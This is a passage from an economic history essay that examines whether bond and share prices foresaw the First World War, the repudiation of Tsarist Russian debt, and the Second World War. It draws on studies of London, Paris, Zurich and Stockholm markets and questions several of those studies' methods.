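Consols show how much the need for cash mattered. Their price fell by 7% between 10 and 31 July, and their loss by the end of the year was 9.3%, so the same method would put the odds of war at about three in four. If the 9.3% excludes July's fall, the odds were a little under a half. Both figures are well above the one from Austrian bonds, even though Britain was much less certain to fight than Austria, so consols must have been falling partly for another reason. German banks began withdrawing deposits from London on 27 July, and the next day the Paris Rothschilds asked their London cousins to sell "a vast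 quantity" of consols for the French government and savings banks. Rothschild refused and warned the prime minister. Investors who needed money quickly sold consols, the safest bonds in the world, because they were normally the easiest to sell.

Comparing one bond with another may be more informative, since the scramble for cash affected all of them. Ferguson calculates that between 18 July and 1 August Russian bonds fell by 8.7% and French bonds by 7.8%, but German bonds by only 4%. He infers that investors expected Germany to win a continental war if Britain stayed out.

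### The exchanges close

Vienna and Budapest closed their exchanges on 27 July, as did Brussels and Antwerp, according to 1914-1918-Online's *War Finance (Belgium)* (2014). St Petersburg followed on 29 July. By the next day there was no real trading anywhere on the continent, and on 31 July London and New York closed too. New York allowed some bond trading from 28 November, and London reopened on 4 January 1915.

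The closures happened because dealers on the London exchange held shares with borrowed money. When foreign clients could no longer send what they owed, and many sellers turned to London from the closed exchanges on the continent, the dealers' shares became worth less than their debts. Banks called in their loans, forcing more sales, which reduced the value of the shares that other borrowers had pledged as security.

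The merchant banks were in similar trouble because they had guaranteed about £350 million of traders' bills, many of them owed by customers in countries that were about to become enemies. The gap between buyers' and sellers' prices for consols widened from an eighth of a point to a full point. The Bank of England raised its interest rate from 3% to 10% within days to keep its gold from leaving the country.

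Closing the exchange stopped the spiral, because without trading there were no new, lower prices on which lenders could base demands for repayment. Ferguson thinks prices would otherwise have collapsed as far as in 1929, or further. But the closure also ended the price record when the odds of war were changing fastest. The last London prices predate both Germany's first declaration of war and the British cabinet's decision on 2 August to intervene. Prices are likely to disappear whenever a political shock is large enough to bankrupt the dealers and banks that keep a market running.

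Some bond trading continued in the street. Ferguson estimated from scattered quotations in *The Times* that by the end of 1914 Russian bonds had fallen by 8.8%, consols by 9.3%, French bonds by 13.2% and Austrian bonds by 23%.

Even after war had begun, these prices were far too high given what it would cost. By 1920 holders of British government bonds had lost 46% after inflation, even counting interest, and holders of British shares had lost 27%. Holders of Austrian and Russian bonds fared worse, as both empires fell apart. Ferguson notes that the belief in a short war was more common among financiers than among soldiers. Financiers needed to know only that war was likely in order to sell, but to price a bond correctly they also had to know that the war would last four years.

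### Why London was surprised

Ferguson argues that investors did not see the war coming. Part of his evidence is that he found no sign that they bought commodities as protection, and little evidence that Londoners moved into American shares, which did far better than British ones over the next nine years. He blames plentiful credit, faith in the British navy and short memories. Few people in finance have more than forty years' experience, and Germany and France had last fought in 1870–71.

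Consol yields had risen by more than a percentage point since 1897. Ferguson attributes the rise mainly to new gold discoveries and the growth of banking. Growing fear of war might also have contributed, and this would be hard to detect because there was no safer bond to compare consols with. But spreads narrowed over the same years, which is evidence against this explanation, since fear of war should have hurt weaker governments most.

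Investors may have been calm because war was in fact unlikely, however. Ferguson himself argues that it was not very probable beforehand, since otherwise more people would have seen it coming. This is close to circular, because a lack of alarm is evidence of low odds only if investors were good judges of the odds. The diplomacy supports his view better, since Russia hesitated for three days before mobilising fully.

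Bond yields were also high enough to allow for a real risk of war. On 10 July German bonds yielded 0.62 percentage points more than consols, and Austrian bonds 1.35 points more. If investors expected a great war to halve the value of German and Austrian bonds, the formula used earlier gives a hazard of up to 1.2% a year for Germany and 2.7% for Austria, equivalent to one such war every 80 years and every 37 years respectively. These are upper limits because the spreads also compensated investors for other risks, but consols were exposed to war too, so the true hazards could have been higher. Investors who had allowed for a risk of this size all along had no reason to sell until it rose.

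A third possibility is that investors knew war could come but could not estimate its probability. In 1937 John Maynard Keynes contrasted roulette, where the chances are known, with matters such as "the prospect of a European war", about which "We simply do not know." In such cases, he wrote, people assume that the present will continue, take existing prices to be correct and copy everybody else. Ferguson thinks this describes 1914 well. Popular novels had imagined a German invasion of England for years, but nobody could calculate its probability. If he is right, the steady price of consols in mid-July did not reflect any forecast, even one of peace.

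Bond prices cannot settle this, because either belief would have kept them steady until the crisis became obvious. Keynes's conduct does not fit his theory well, though. During the crisis he bought shares in the mining company Rio Tinto and the Canadian Pacific railway because he assumed that Russia and Germany would stay out of a war between Austria and Serbia. He lost heavily, but he had judged the odds and bet on them. Investors in the 1930s also sold the bonds of threatened countries well before war came, so they evidently thought they could judge such a risk.

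Low odds of war reasonably explain the calm up to about 10 July. They explain the next fortnight less well, because the market slide in Vienna and the fall in Austrian bonds were public, and London investors treated them as Austria's problem. Austrian bonds gave about three weeks' warning of Britain's entry into the war on 4 August, and consols gave about one week's. The London exchange was shut for the last four days of that week.

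## Tsarist bonds before and after the Russian Revolution, 1915 to 1919

Russian bonds lost less than a tenth of their London price in the first five months of the First World War. In March 1917 a revolution ended the monarchy, and in November the Bolsheviks, a party of revolutionary communists, seized power. On 8 February 1918 their government published a decree repudiating every bond the Tsar's government had issued. The next day one of the largest Russian loans still traded in Paris at 55% of its face value.

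### Who held the debt

France was Russia's main foreign lender. When the French government counted claims on Russia in 1919, 1.6 million people registered. Oosterlinck cites estimates that Russian securities made up a third of French-owned foreign securities and about 4.5% of French private wealth. France held 40% to 45% of the Russian state's debt. Bonin (2018), in *Les emprunts russes sur la place de Paris*, puts the share at four fifths. Foreigners held only half of the debt in 1913, so he probably means four fifths of the foreign-held half.

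French savers bought these bonds partly for the income, since Russian loans paid 4% or 5% a year when most European government bonds paid 3% or less. The French government wanted Russia as a military ally against Germany, so from the 1890s it helped to sell Russian loans, urged bankers to support them, and traded access to the Paris exchange for military commitments. Many buyers therefore felt that their government had vouched for Russia, although it had never guaranteed the bonds.

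In December 1905, during an earlier revolution, a workers' council in St Petersburg warned that it would not honour the Tsar's next big loan, according to International Viewpoint's *Russian loans never die*. Paris banks sold the 2.25 billion franc loan six months later anyway. In July 1914 Russian bonds yielded only 0.83 percentage points more than British consols. If investors expected a revolution to cost them three quarters of their money, that spread would compensate them for about one revolution every ninety years.

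The Bolsheviks repudiated the debt for political as well as financial reasons. In the Cyprus Mail's *The Bolsheviks to Putin* (2022), Hassan Malik, who wrote a history of the episode, paraphrases their position as "we are not paying and even if we could, we wouldn't pay".

### No alarm before March 1917

Landon-Lane and Oosterlinck (2005), in *Hope springs eternal*, looked for early signs of trouble in the Paris price of a Tsarist bond between 1915 and 1919. But French events also moved this price. When German troops advanced on Paris, people sold assets of all kinds, including Russian bonds.

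To separate French from Russian influences on the Russian bond's price, Landon-Lane and Oosterlinck used a structural vector autoregression, a statistical model that predicts several prices from the recent history of all of them. Their model used the prices of the Russian bond and the 3% rente, the standard French government bond. They counted any movement the model failed to predict as a shock, then isolated the shocks to the Russian bond that were uncorrelated with shocks to the rente. Roughly speaking, they attributed an unexpected 2% fall in the Russian bond to Russia if the rente stood still, and to France if the rente also fell unexpectedly by 2%.

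They found no major Russian shock before the revolution of 1917. This is good evidence that no single piece of news from Russia alarmed investors in Paris in 1915 or 1916, but weaker evidence that those investors saw no danger. A slow loss of confidence would have caused many small falls in price rather than a major shock. The method would also miss part of any fear that Russia's collapse would help Germany win the war, because that fear would have lowered French bond prices too.

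Another reason for the calm was that, from the start of the war, the French and British governments advanced the money for Russia's interest payments, partly to avoid shipping gold that the enemy might seize. A French bondholder in 1916 was in practice receiving interest from France, so the bonds' price reflected French credit as well as Russian.

Bernal, Oosterlinck and Szafarz (2008), in *Observing bailout expectations during a total eclipse of the sun*, followed another loan, a 4.5% bond issued in 1909. Its price was still fairly high when the monarchy fell and then declined gradually. The highest Paris price after January 1916 was 81.5% of face value. Before the repudiation decree appeared, the bond had already fallen as low as 46% in Paris and 40% in London. Bond prices thus gave no useful warning of the revolution. They fell for months before the repudiation, but by then it was public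 knowledge that the government that had borrowed the money was gone.

### Shares in Petrograd

Investors inside Russia were closer to events but did no better. The Petrograd stock exchange closed just before the war in 1914. Dealers started meeting privately in a bank that September, and the finance ministry tolerated the meetings. *Stock Exchange and Commercial Banks during the First World War* (Lizunov 2023) describes a boom that began in the spring of 1915 and raised the prices of many securities by 40% to 100%. By 1916 many shares cost more than before the war.

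The official exchange reopened on 6 February 1917. Lizunov's *Exchanges during the First World War* (2015) reports daily turnover of 75 to 100 million roubles. Prices were still rising on 8 March, the day mass unrest began in Petrograd. They fell sharply on 9 and 10 March, and the exchange held no more official sessions before the Tsar abdicated on 15 March.

Much of the share boom a month before the revolution was a flight from the currency, so it does not by itself show that investors failed to see the revolution coming. 1914-1918-online's *War Finance (Russian Empire)* notes that in early 1914 most observers would have rated Russia a solid borrower with a rouble fully backed by gold. The government then paid for the war partly by printing money. People whose cash was losing value bought shares in arms, metal and oil companies, whose profits were growing. A share that rose by half may still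 have bought less bread than before. A group of banks had also agreed to support share prices with up to 100 million roubles, an arrangement that ran until the end of 1916.

Still, anyone who feared that a revolution would seize the companies had little reason to buy shares as protection against inflation. Bankers seem not to have feared this even after the Tsar fell. Most welcomed the change, and the large Petrograd banks gave 200,000 roubles each to the revolution. Ten new banks opened in Russia during 1917. Unofficial share trading resumed in June, and buyers returned. In early September the banks discussed burning all the securities in their vaults and giving the owners receipts, but they were worried about the approaching German army. In December the Bolsheviks seized the private banks, and in January 1918 they banned all dealings in securities.

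### A worthless bond at half price

The Paris price of the 1906 loan reacted to the repudiation mostly before it was official. Reports of a draft decree reached western Europe in mid-January 1918, and the bond fell from 56% of face value to 50.75% within days. It then recovered. The price did not move on 8 February, when *Pravda* printed the decree, but fell 2.7% over the following week.

From then until the end of 1919 the bond never closed below 45%, and on 21 October 1919 it stood at 62.5%. Ferguson gives a price below 45% at the time of the default. Oosterlinck's series is the better record because it gives daily prices for one named bond from the official list of the Paris exchange. Ferguson's lower figure may be for a different bond or market. The 1909 loan, which paid less interest, fell as low as 37.7% in Paris and 35% in London.

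At a price of 55, investors were paying for the 1906 loan as if they expected, on average, to get back a little over half of what Russia had promised them. French government 3% bonds traded at between 61% and 65% of face value in 1918 and 1919, according to International Viewpoint, so they yielded nearly 5%. A safe bond that paid 5 a year, as the 1906 loan was supposed to, would therefore have cost close to 100.

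Oosterlinck treats the price as a peso problem and identifies three parties that might have repaid the bondholders. The first was a new Russian government formed by the anti-Bolshevik "White" armies, which were fighting the Red Army in the civil war. The others were France and the new states breaking away from the Russian empire.

### A White victory

The White leaders needed Western weapons and promised to pay Russia's debts. Admiral Kolchak, who ruled much of Siberia, recognised the debts in November 1918. The 1906 bond rose by only 1.6%, presumably because investors had expected him to. Its price responded much more to the fighting. The table shows how the bond moved on the day of various events and over seven days.

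| Date | Event | One day | Seven days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 January 1918 | Bolsheviks adopt a draft repudiation decree | +0.5% | −8.9% |
| 31 January 1918 | France says it will pay the February interest | +4.6% | 0.0% |
| 8 February 1918 | *Pravda* prints the decree | 0.0% | −2.7% |
| 30 April 1918 | Rumours of a counter-revolution in Russia | +8.7% | +10.9% |
| 26 September 1918 | Ukraine recognises the debt; final Allied offensive in France | +5.3% | +11.5% |
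| 21 November 1918 | Kolchak recognises the debt | +1.6% | +1.6% |
| 3 May 1919 | Peace terms reserve Russia's claim to German reparations | +5.4% | +2.7% |
| 14 October 1919 | White troops reach Orel, on the road to Moscow | 0.0% | +10.6% |
| 14 November 1919 | Kolchak's capital falls; Whites beaten near Petrograd | −0.4% | −4.3% |

The bond generally rose when the Whites advanced and fell when they retreated. It climbed from May to July 1919 and again in October, when one White army was in the suburbs of Petrograd and another had taken Orel. The price of 62.5% dates from the day after the southern army was beaten and began a general retreat. News from Russia travelled slowly, so investors in Paris were probably still reacting to the capture of Orel.

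Matching price changes to single events is much less reliable. Oosterlinck lists 29 unusually large changes over the two years and found no explanation for nine of them. Some of the matches he did find seem to make no sense. The bond rose by 10% in the week after the Bolsheviks shot the Tsar and his family, and it fell by 5% on the day Kolchak's army took the city of Perm. A successful French counter-offensive on the Western Front at the time of the Tsar's death may explain the rise.

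The Bolsheviks also offered several times to pay part of the debt in exchange for peace or trade. In mid-January 1919 their envoy told the British in Stockholm that Russia would compromise, and the bond rose by 9% in a week. Three weeks later the Bolsheviks said they were ready to recognise the debts, and the price fell slightly. The Soviet foreign minister offered payment again in November, and the price fell by 1.6% in a week. Investors learned within a month or so to ignore these offers.

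### New states

International law gave bondholders some claim on the countries that were leaving the Russian empire. When Bulgaria, Serbia and Montenegro gained land from the Ottoman empire in 1878, the Treaty of Berlin assigned them a share of the Ottoman debt. But the powers did not settle the shares until the 1920s, which made the precedent less encouraging.

By the end of August 1918, some thirty governments were operating on former Russian territory. Only Ukraine's made a significant early promise on Tsarist bonds. On 26 September it promised to advance interest on them, though only on those held in Ukrainian banks, and a French financial paper ran the headline "The Tsarist bonds are recognised". The bond rose 5.3% that day, but the Allies also began their last great offensive on the Western Front, so nobody can separate the two effects. Ukraine never paid the bondholders. In 1920 a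 Ukrainian delegation in exile accepted responsibility for 30% of the debt, so even a firm promise from Ukraine would have supported only part of the price.

### A French rescue

French holders had a better precedent for repayment in their own country. In the 1860s France had installed Maximilian, an Austrian archduke, as emperor of Mexico and encouraged its citizens to lend to him. Benito Juárez, the president who overthrew him, refused to recognise the loans. The French government accepted a moral duty to the lenders and repaid about half of what they had invested.

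In the Russian case France had been even more active in promoting the loans, and the 1.6 million families who held them were a powerful body of voters. The French government guaranteed the interest due in January 1918. On 31 January, eight days before *Pravda* printed the decree repudiating the debt, the finance minister said France would pay February's interest too. He stressed that the measure was temporary, but the promise gave bondholders little reason to rush to sell when Russia repudiated.

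France stopped paying interest on Russian bonds after the Bolsheviks signed a separate peace with Germany in March 1918. That September, it let bondholders use unpaid Russian coupons to pay for up to half of their subscription to a new French war loan. Holders used about 265 million francs' worth of coupons, less than 2% of the 15 to 18 billion francs that foreigners had invested in Russia before the war. In May 1919 the finance minister proposed repeating the offer, but his colleagues rejected the idea.

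Other governments were more generous to their citizens. Japan bought back Russian bonds from its own investors, who lost nothing. Italy exchanged them for Italian bonds worth about half their face value. The Bolsheviks agreed to pay German holders as part of the peace with Germany, and sent gold to do so. French holders could see that such rescues were common.

### The same bond in two cities

When several parties might repay a bond, its price can be higher than any one of them would justify. Oosterlinck and Ureche-Rangau (2008), in *Multiple Potential Payers and Sovereign Bond Prices*, found that having several possible payers raised the value of the Russian bonds and made it more stable, much as owning several different assets does. Suppose investors saw a 40% chance that the Whites would win and pay in full and, if the Whites lost, a 50% chance that France would pay half, as it had for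 Mexican bonds. A bond with a face value of 100 would then be worth 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0.5 × 50 = 55.

London prices can be used to check how much of the French price came from hopes of a French rescue. Normally, traders keep a bond's price the same in two cities by buying it where it is cheaper and selling it where it is more expensive. Wartime law stopped this arbitrage. Britain banned it when the London exchange reopened in January 1915, and France blocked most sales of foreign-owned securities a year later. Until the end of August 1919, a Russian bond in London had to stay there. British holders also expected less help from their government than French holders did, because Britain seldom rescued bondholders and few of its voters owned Russian bonds.

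Bernal and colleagues compared the 1909 bond's prices in Paris and London on 665 days. Before the repudiation, the bond averaged 72.5% of face value in Paris and 72.6% in London. Afterwards it averaged 47.7% in Paris and 44.8% in London, a gap of about three points, or 6% of the price. The correlation between daily returns in the two cities also fell, from 0.56 to 0.12, where 1 means they moved together perfectly and 0 means they were unrelated.

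Bernal and colleagues conclude that hopes of a rescue are the only credible explanation for the gap. They reject the idea that Paris prices were higher because the bond was easier to sell there, since it was also easier to sell there before the repudiation, when there was no gap. But ease of sale matters far more when most holders want to sell, so it could have begun to affect prices in 1918. The exchange rate could also account for some of the gap, which tended to widen over time. The franc fell steeply against the pound from March 1919, and holders could choose payment in any of several currencies at fixed rates. A bond payable in pounds should then have become more expensive in francs, even without hopes of a rescue.

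The gap between the Paris and London prices was small, even if all of it reflected hope of a French rescue. If investors had held the beliefs in the example above, the bond would have cost 55 in Paris and 40 in London, a difference of 15 points, but the real difference was about three. If a rescue meant repayment of half the face value, a three-point gap implies only about a 6% chance that French holders would need a rescue and get one. British investors had little hope of help from their government, yet they were paying 94% of the French price.

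This contradicts Oosterlinck's suggestion in 2004 that the prospect of a French takeover of the debt was probably the main reason for the high price, and agrees better with his later work. *Hope Springs Eternal* (Oosterlinck and Bulger, 2016), a book on the French bondholders, still treats a French rescue as one of several legitimate hopes. But its statistical chapter, *Recent Econometric and Financial Research*, finds that the civil war influenced prices most, and that hopes of French repayment were strong in 1920 but weaker before. Landon-Lane and Oosterlinck had linked the shocks of 1918 mainly to rescues and those of 1919 to the White armies and talks with the Soviets. Their results and the chapter's can both be right if announcements from Paris caused some of the sudden jumps in 1918 while the chance of a White victory accounted for most of the price.

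### How real were the prices?

Part of the puzzle may be that few people could sell at the quoted prices. The Paris exchange did not record how many Russian bonds changed hands, so Oosterlinck estimated activity from newspapers and the number of price changes each day. He estimates that the market was quiet for about fifteen of the twenty-four months, including January to July 1918. Nobody could therefore have sold a large holding at the 55% price quoted the day after the repudiation, and a holder who tried might have got much less.

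In October 1919, by contrast, trading was active, and the bond still cost more than 60% of face value. But trading generally increased when the Whites were winning, so the busiest days were also the most hopeful. In August 1919 the journal *Le Rentier* wrote that the quoted prices were mainly those of speculators willing to take a large risk on Russia's recovery. Bonin criticizes Oosterlinck for leaving out banks and other institutions, which had influence because they held large blocks of Russian securities. If some of them chose not to sell, the price reflected the views of a smaller, more optimistic group.

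### Reasonable hope or slow learning

The peso problem explains the Russian bond prices a little too easily, because with enough possible rescuers almost any price can be defended after the fact. A price that allows for an unlikely rescue also looks the same as one set by investors who can't accept a loss. The two explanations differ in how the price should move when a possible rescue falls through. It should fall promptly and sharply if investors were weighing the odds sensibly, but drift down long after the news if they were slow to learn.

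Until October 1919, the evidence mostly suggests that investors were sensible. The bond fell on the first reports of repudiation, weeks before the decree. Investors stopped believing Soviet promises after the first few. The Whites had Allied money and weapons and came within reach of both Petrograd and Moscow. A speculator who bought at 55 in February 1918 and sold at 62.5 in October 1919 made nearly 14% before inflation, although the bond had stopped paying interest.

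The bond's price in the last weeks of 1919 is harder to justify. On 14 November the Bolsheviks took Kolchak's capital and defeated the White army outside Petrograd, less than a month after the White army in the south had begun to retreat. The bond lost 4.3% in a week. If hopes of a White victory had supported most of the price, as the small gap between Paris and London suggests, it should have fallen much further. Investors may have begun to count on a French rescue instead, which would fit the finding that expectations of one were strong in 1920. The London comparison ends in August 1919, so it can't be used to test this. Unless a rescue had become several times more likely within a few months, the price was higher than the state of the war justified.

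France never took over the debt. In 1926 the Soviet government offered to pay 60 million francs a year if France lent the money straight back for Russian purchases, but the talks failed. A few of the bonds stayed on the Paris exchange until the 1990s, when Russia agreed to pay French holders a small part of what they were owed.

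## European bonds and the approach of the Second World War, 1933 to 1940

Many London money managers of the 1930s had seen the stock exchange close in 1914 and Russian, German and Austrian investments then lose most of their value. They also had far more warning than the five weeks of 1914. Adolf Hitler became chancellor of Germany on 30 January 1933. He brought back conscription in March 1935, sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland in March 1936 and annexed Austria in March 1938. He took the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia that autumn and the rest of the Czech lands in March 1939. Germany invaded Poland on 1 September 1939, and Britain and France declared war two days later.

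Ferguson suggests that investors "priced war in" at least one year ahead, and perhaps as many as three. If he is right, they did much better than investors did before 1914 or 1917.

### Signs of alarm in London

German bonds began to fall in London almost as soon as Hitler took office. French bonds began to fall in 1935, before German troops entered the Rhineland. Polish bonds became less steady from the spring of 1936, and Czech bonds from the spring of 1938. Shares in Vickers, Britain's biggest arms manufacturer, rose fivefold between 1933 and 1936.

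From February 1938 the pound slipped against the dollar, and the London price of gold rose by 8% before the end of the year. The Bank of England's weekly statements show that gold and dollars were leaving more than a year and a half before the war. Among five large companies that Ferguson tracked through 1938, the worst performer was Cunard, a transatlantic passenger line whose investors could remember German submarines sinking passenger ships.

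In the Munich agreement of 30 September 1938, Britain and France let Germany take the Sudetenland. Bond prices jumped, but most only returned to the downward trend they had been on before the previous week's heavy selling.

Many leading figures in London were more hopeful in public than these prices imply. The *Financial Times* supported appeasing Hitler. In April 1935 the governor of the Bank of England, Montagu Norman, called war "as remote as the Millennium". *The Economist* disagreed, and wrote just after the Munich agreement that few people in the City had failed to see "the strong possibility of an armed conflict".

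Some of Ferguson's signs are evidence of rearmament rather than of war. Britain would order weapons to deter Hitler as well as to fight him, so Vickers could expect large profits even if peace held. If Europeans had been moving their wealth to safety early, foreigners' net assets in the United States should also have grown, but they shrank by about $600 million between 1936 and 1938 and rose sharply only in 1939 and 1940.

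### Prices in Zurich

The Zurich exchange offers a cleaner test than London. Switzerland was neutral, and its government did not control bond prices or keep foreign investors out. The foreign bonds on the exchange paid in Swiss francs, so their holders did not lose if the borrower's currency fell. For *History as Reflected in Capital Markets* (2000), Frey and Kucher collected monthly Zurich prices for the bonds of Germany, Austria, France, Belgium and Switzerland, mostly from December 1933 to December 1948.

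They first identified jumps in the prices, and only then looked for events that matched them. To find the jumps, they took 36 months at a time and predicted each month's price from the previous month's price and from an index of all government bonds in Zurich. They tested whether the average had jumped in the middle of the period, then moved the period forward by a month and tested again. Because the method removes movements common to all the bonds, a 17% break in the German series means that German bonds fell 17% relative to the others.

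| Bonds | Austria annexed, March 1938 | Czech lands occupied, March 1939 | Poland invaded, September 1939 | Belgium and France invaded, May 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austrian | −46% | no break | −46% | no break |
| German | no break | −17% | −39% | no break |
| French | no break | no break | −25% | −31% |
| Belgian | no break | no break | −10% | −35% |
| Swiss | no break | no break | +3% | +4% |

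The French and Belgian figures for May 1940 compare the last price before trading stopped with the first price after it resumed. Some of the other breaks fall a month before or after the event.

German bonds did not react to the occupation of the Rhineland, the annexation of Austria or Germany's surrender in May 1945. By the time of the surrender, they had already fallen 34% that February, when the Allies agreed at Yalta to demand unconditional surrender and divide the country into occupation zones.

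Some of Frey and Kucher's matches between bond prices and events look doubtful. They attribute a 4% fall in French bonds in May 1936 to the occupation of the Rhineland, which had happened two months earlier. The election of the left-wing Popular Front at the start of that May fits the date better. They link a 7% rise in Swiss bonds in September 1936 to the Berlin Olympics, which had ended in August. The Swiss government devalued the franc on 26 September. Frey and Kucher reason that a devaluation would have raised all the bonds equally and so would not have affected their test, but Swiss bonds need not have risen by the same percentage as those of weaker governments.

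### Default and devaluation

A bond can lose value before a war because the borrower has stopped paying. Papadia and Schioppa (2024), in *Foreign Debt, Capital Controls, and Secondary Markets*, describe how Germany restricted the use of foreign currency from the summer of 1931, eighteen months before Hitler took power. In May 1933 the government cut payments on the Dawes and Young loans, which Germany had sold abroad in 1924 and 1930 as part of settling its war reparations. In mid-1934 it stopped sending payments abroad. Germany's official reserves of gold and foreign currency had fallen from 920 million marks at the end of 1932 to 80 million at the end of 1934. Investors therefore had good reason to sell German bonds in 1933 and 1934 even if they expected peace.

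Germany's selective default weakens one of Frey and Kucher's arguments. They infer that war preparations caused the steady decline of bond prices in Zurich before 1939, partly because all five governments were still paying interest. But Germany paid some foreign bondholders and not others, and treated the British and French better than the Americans, Swiss and Dutch (Accominotti, Albers and colleagues, 2024). As a result, German bonds cost much less in New York and on the continent than in London.

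British holders received favourable treatment, so London is a better place than Zurich to look for fear of war in German bond prices. *German Debt Traded in London During the Second World War* (Brown and Burdekin, 2002) follows one bond from 1924 and one from 1930 throughout Hitler's rule. It finds major turning points after the return of conscription in 1935, the outbreak of war in 1939 and the Allied landings in Normandy in June 1944. The bonds fell steadily after 1935, by which time Germany had already defaulted. Brown and Burdekin conclude that bondholders recognised the danger in Hitler's programme.

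The Zurich prices do not support the claim that investors foresaw the war four years ahead. German bonds partly recovered there in 1937 and 1938, as German output grew and the foreign share of the government's debt shrank. Investors may still have feared war during the recovery. According to Papadia and Schioppa, private German buyers bought back a third of the country's long-term foreign debt during the 1930s, usually at a discount, and their purchases would have supported prices.

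London and Zurich prices also diverged for French bonds, and here the reason is clearer. France devalued the franc in September 1936. The French bond in Ferguson's London series was probably payable in francs, so a British holder had reason to sell in 1935 whether or not they expected war. French bonds in Zurich paid Swiss francs, and their prices stayed fairly stable until the middle of 1938. Most of the fall in London before then was therefore probably due to the currency.

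German bonds in Zurich also began their last peacetime fall in mid-1938, and the drain on the Bank of England's reserves had started that February. These declines began fourteen to eighteen months before the war, which is close to the shorter of Ferguson's two estimates. They did not reflect fear of war alone, because business was weak in 1938. *The Economist* noted that conditions in the City had been "distinctly depressed for many months" before the Czech crisis.

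### How likely investors thought war was

The index of all government bonds in Zurich fell by about 8% in early 1939 and by 26% in September 1939. A bond worth 100 before the two falls would have dropped to 92 and then to 68. If investors had been sure of war, prices would have fallen little when it came. Only 8 of the 32 points were lost before the invasion of Poland, which implies that investors had put the chance of war at about one in four. The same calculation for German bonds, which fell by 17% and then 39%, gives about one in three.

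Both figures are probably too low because the method detects sudden jumps and misses the slow decline that began in mid-1938. They would also be too low if investors panicked in September and sold too cheaply, since the loss they had expected from war would then be smaller and the probability they had given it higher. But a fall of a quarter in one month is hard to reconcile with investors having fully allowed for the war a year earlier. They seem to have treated it as a serious danger that might still be avoided.

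British banks were slower to act than bondholders. In July 1931 Germany stopped normal repayment of its commercial debts, and foreign banks accepted limited payments under the Standstill agreement. Billings, in *Managing Risk or Appeasing the Nazis*, finds that the British banks seemed less aggressive than most other creditors in reducing what Germany owed them. He reports that historians have variously called this pragmatism and appeasement. A bank that sold a frozen loan had to accept a loss at once, so the British banks' patience is only weak evidence that they expected peace, and it is no evidence that they foresaw war.

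### Denmark, Norway, Finland and Sweden

Waldenström and Frey (2006), in *Using Markets to Measure Pre-War Threat Assessments*, looked for signs of alarm in four countries that hoped to stay neutral, using daily and weekly government bond yields in Copenhagen, Oslo, Helsinki and Stockholm from 1938 to 1940. Their statistical method splits each series into stretches with different average yields and chooses the dates that fit best, without any information about events. Each stretch had to last at least a tenth of the series, about sixteen weeks in Stockholm, so a short scare such as Munich could not show up.

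The table gives the main changes in yields in Stockholm, in percentage points.

| Bonds | Nazi-Soviet pact and invasion of Poland, August–September 1939 | Soviet attack on Finland, December 1939 | Spring 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | +8.6 | +20.8 | −13.0 (peace with the Soviet Union) |
| Norwegian | +2.0 | +1.8 | +3.3 (German invasion) |
| Danish | +1.4 | +2.2 | +3.6 (German invasion) |
| Swedish | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.2 (neighbours invaded) |

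Investors showed very little concern before late August 1939. The annexation of Austria did not move any of these bonds. The occupation of the Czech lands raised Danish yields in Stockholm by 0.4 points but had almost no effect on the others. The first jump in Copenhagen came on 25 August, two days after Germany and the Soviet Union signed their non-aggression pact. For these countries, bond prices gave no useful warning of the European war, but they gave three to seven months' warning that it might spread north.

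Yields rose much less on the local exchanges than in Stockholm. In early September 1939 the yield on Finnish bonds rose by 0.6 points in Helsinki and by 8.6 in Stockholm. Waldenström has argued that governments in trouble tend to pay their own citizens before foreigners, which would make their debt riskier for foreigners to hold. Investors elsewhere shared part of the alarm in Copenhagen. The gap between Danish yields there and Swiss yields rose only moderately during 1939, and the gap with Swedish yields shrank.

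Investors in Oslo misjudged the risk of war in the weeks before Germany invaded Norway. When Finland and the Soviet Union stopped fighting in March 1940, Norwegian yields in Oslo fell by 0.55 percentage points, reversing about two fifths of their rise since the previous summer, while yields in Stockholm did not fall. Germany invaded on 9 April, less than four weeks after the fighting in Finland stopped.

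Even so, investors took the danger more seriously than many others. Waldenström and Frey compared the yields with the work of nineteen Nordic historians, most of whom describe a public that felt safe. Finland began sending troops home from the front in mid-November 1939, two weeks before the Soviet attack, although Finnish bonds in Stockholm already yielded about 11%.

The Stockholm bond market stayed open during the invasions, so its prices can be used to estimate how likely investors had thought war was. The yield on Danish bonds was about 7.5% just before the invasion and reached about 19% in the first week after it. Waldenström and Frey divide the first yield by the second and interpret the result, 40%, as the probability of war that investors had assigned before the invasion. They get 35% for Finland and 54% for Norway.

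This shortcut is not quite sound, because it would imply a 16% chance of war even for a bond that yielded 3% and that nobody thought was in danger. Probability times loss should be applied to prices. In April 1940 a Danish bond that paid 4 a year until 1956 would have been worth about 113 at a yield of 3%, roughly its level in early 1938. It was worth 68 at 7.5%, its yield before the invasion, and 26 at 19%, the yield it eventually reached. The bond had therefore lost 45 of the eventual 87 points before the invasion, which implies about a one in two chance of war. The same method gives about two in five for Finland and one in two for Norway.

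Prices in the week after an invasion also reflect some panic. Danish yields averaged about 10.5% over the rest of 1940. If investors expected only that much damage, they had put the chance of war at about 70% before the invasion.

### Who would be occupied

In September 1939 investors in Stockholm judged that the danger had risen most for Finland, then Norway, then Denmark, and least for Sweden. The Soviet Union attacked Finland that November, Germany attacked Denmark and Norway in April 1940, and no country attacked Sweden. Swedish bonds may look a little safer than they were, because most of their holders in Stockholm were probably Swedes, who could expect their government to pay them first.

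Zurich prices were also accurate about neutral Belgium and Switzerland. Investors marked down Belgian bonds by 10% around the outbreak of war and marked up Swiss ones by 3%. Germany invaded Belgium eight months later and left Switzerland alone. It had done the same in 1914, so investors may have expected a repeat. That reasoning would have misled them about Denmark and Norway, which Germany invaded in 1940 although they had stayed out of the First World War.

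Investors did not expect Germany to gain from starting the war, since its bonds lost more in September 1939 than those of France or Belgium. They became more optimistic after Germany's victories in 1940, when its bonds returned to their pre-war level, but the bonds began their final decline in the second half of 1941.

### Which assets would lose

Bondholders overestimated their eventual losses. Belgian bonds fell to about 30% of face value in 1940 and were back at full value by 1946. German bonds fell as low as 15% before the currency reform of 1948 and stood at almost 100% at the end of 1955. All four foreign governments that Frey and Kucher studied eventually resumed payment, but none made up the interest it had missed. A Swiss holder of German bonds received nothing between June 1943 and August 1953.

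Investors in Zurich had priced these bonds as if they might be repudiated, as the Tsar's had been. Investors in London were more hopeful, at least about Germany. Brown and Burdekin found that German bonds recovered there during the war, apparently because investors expected Hitler to be overthrown and Germany to settle with its foreign creditors. British holders could perhaps expect better terms because their government would help draft the peace treaty.

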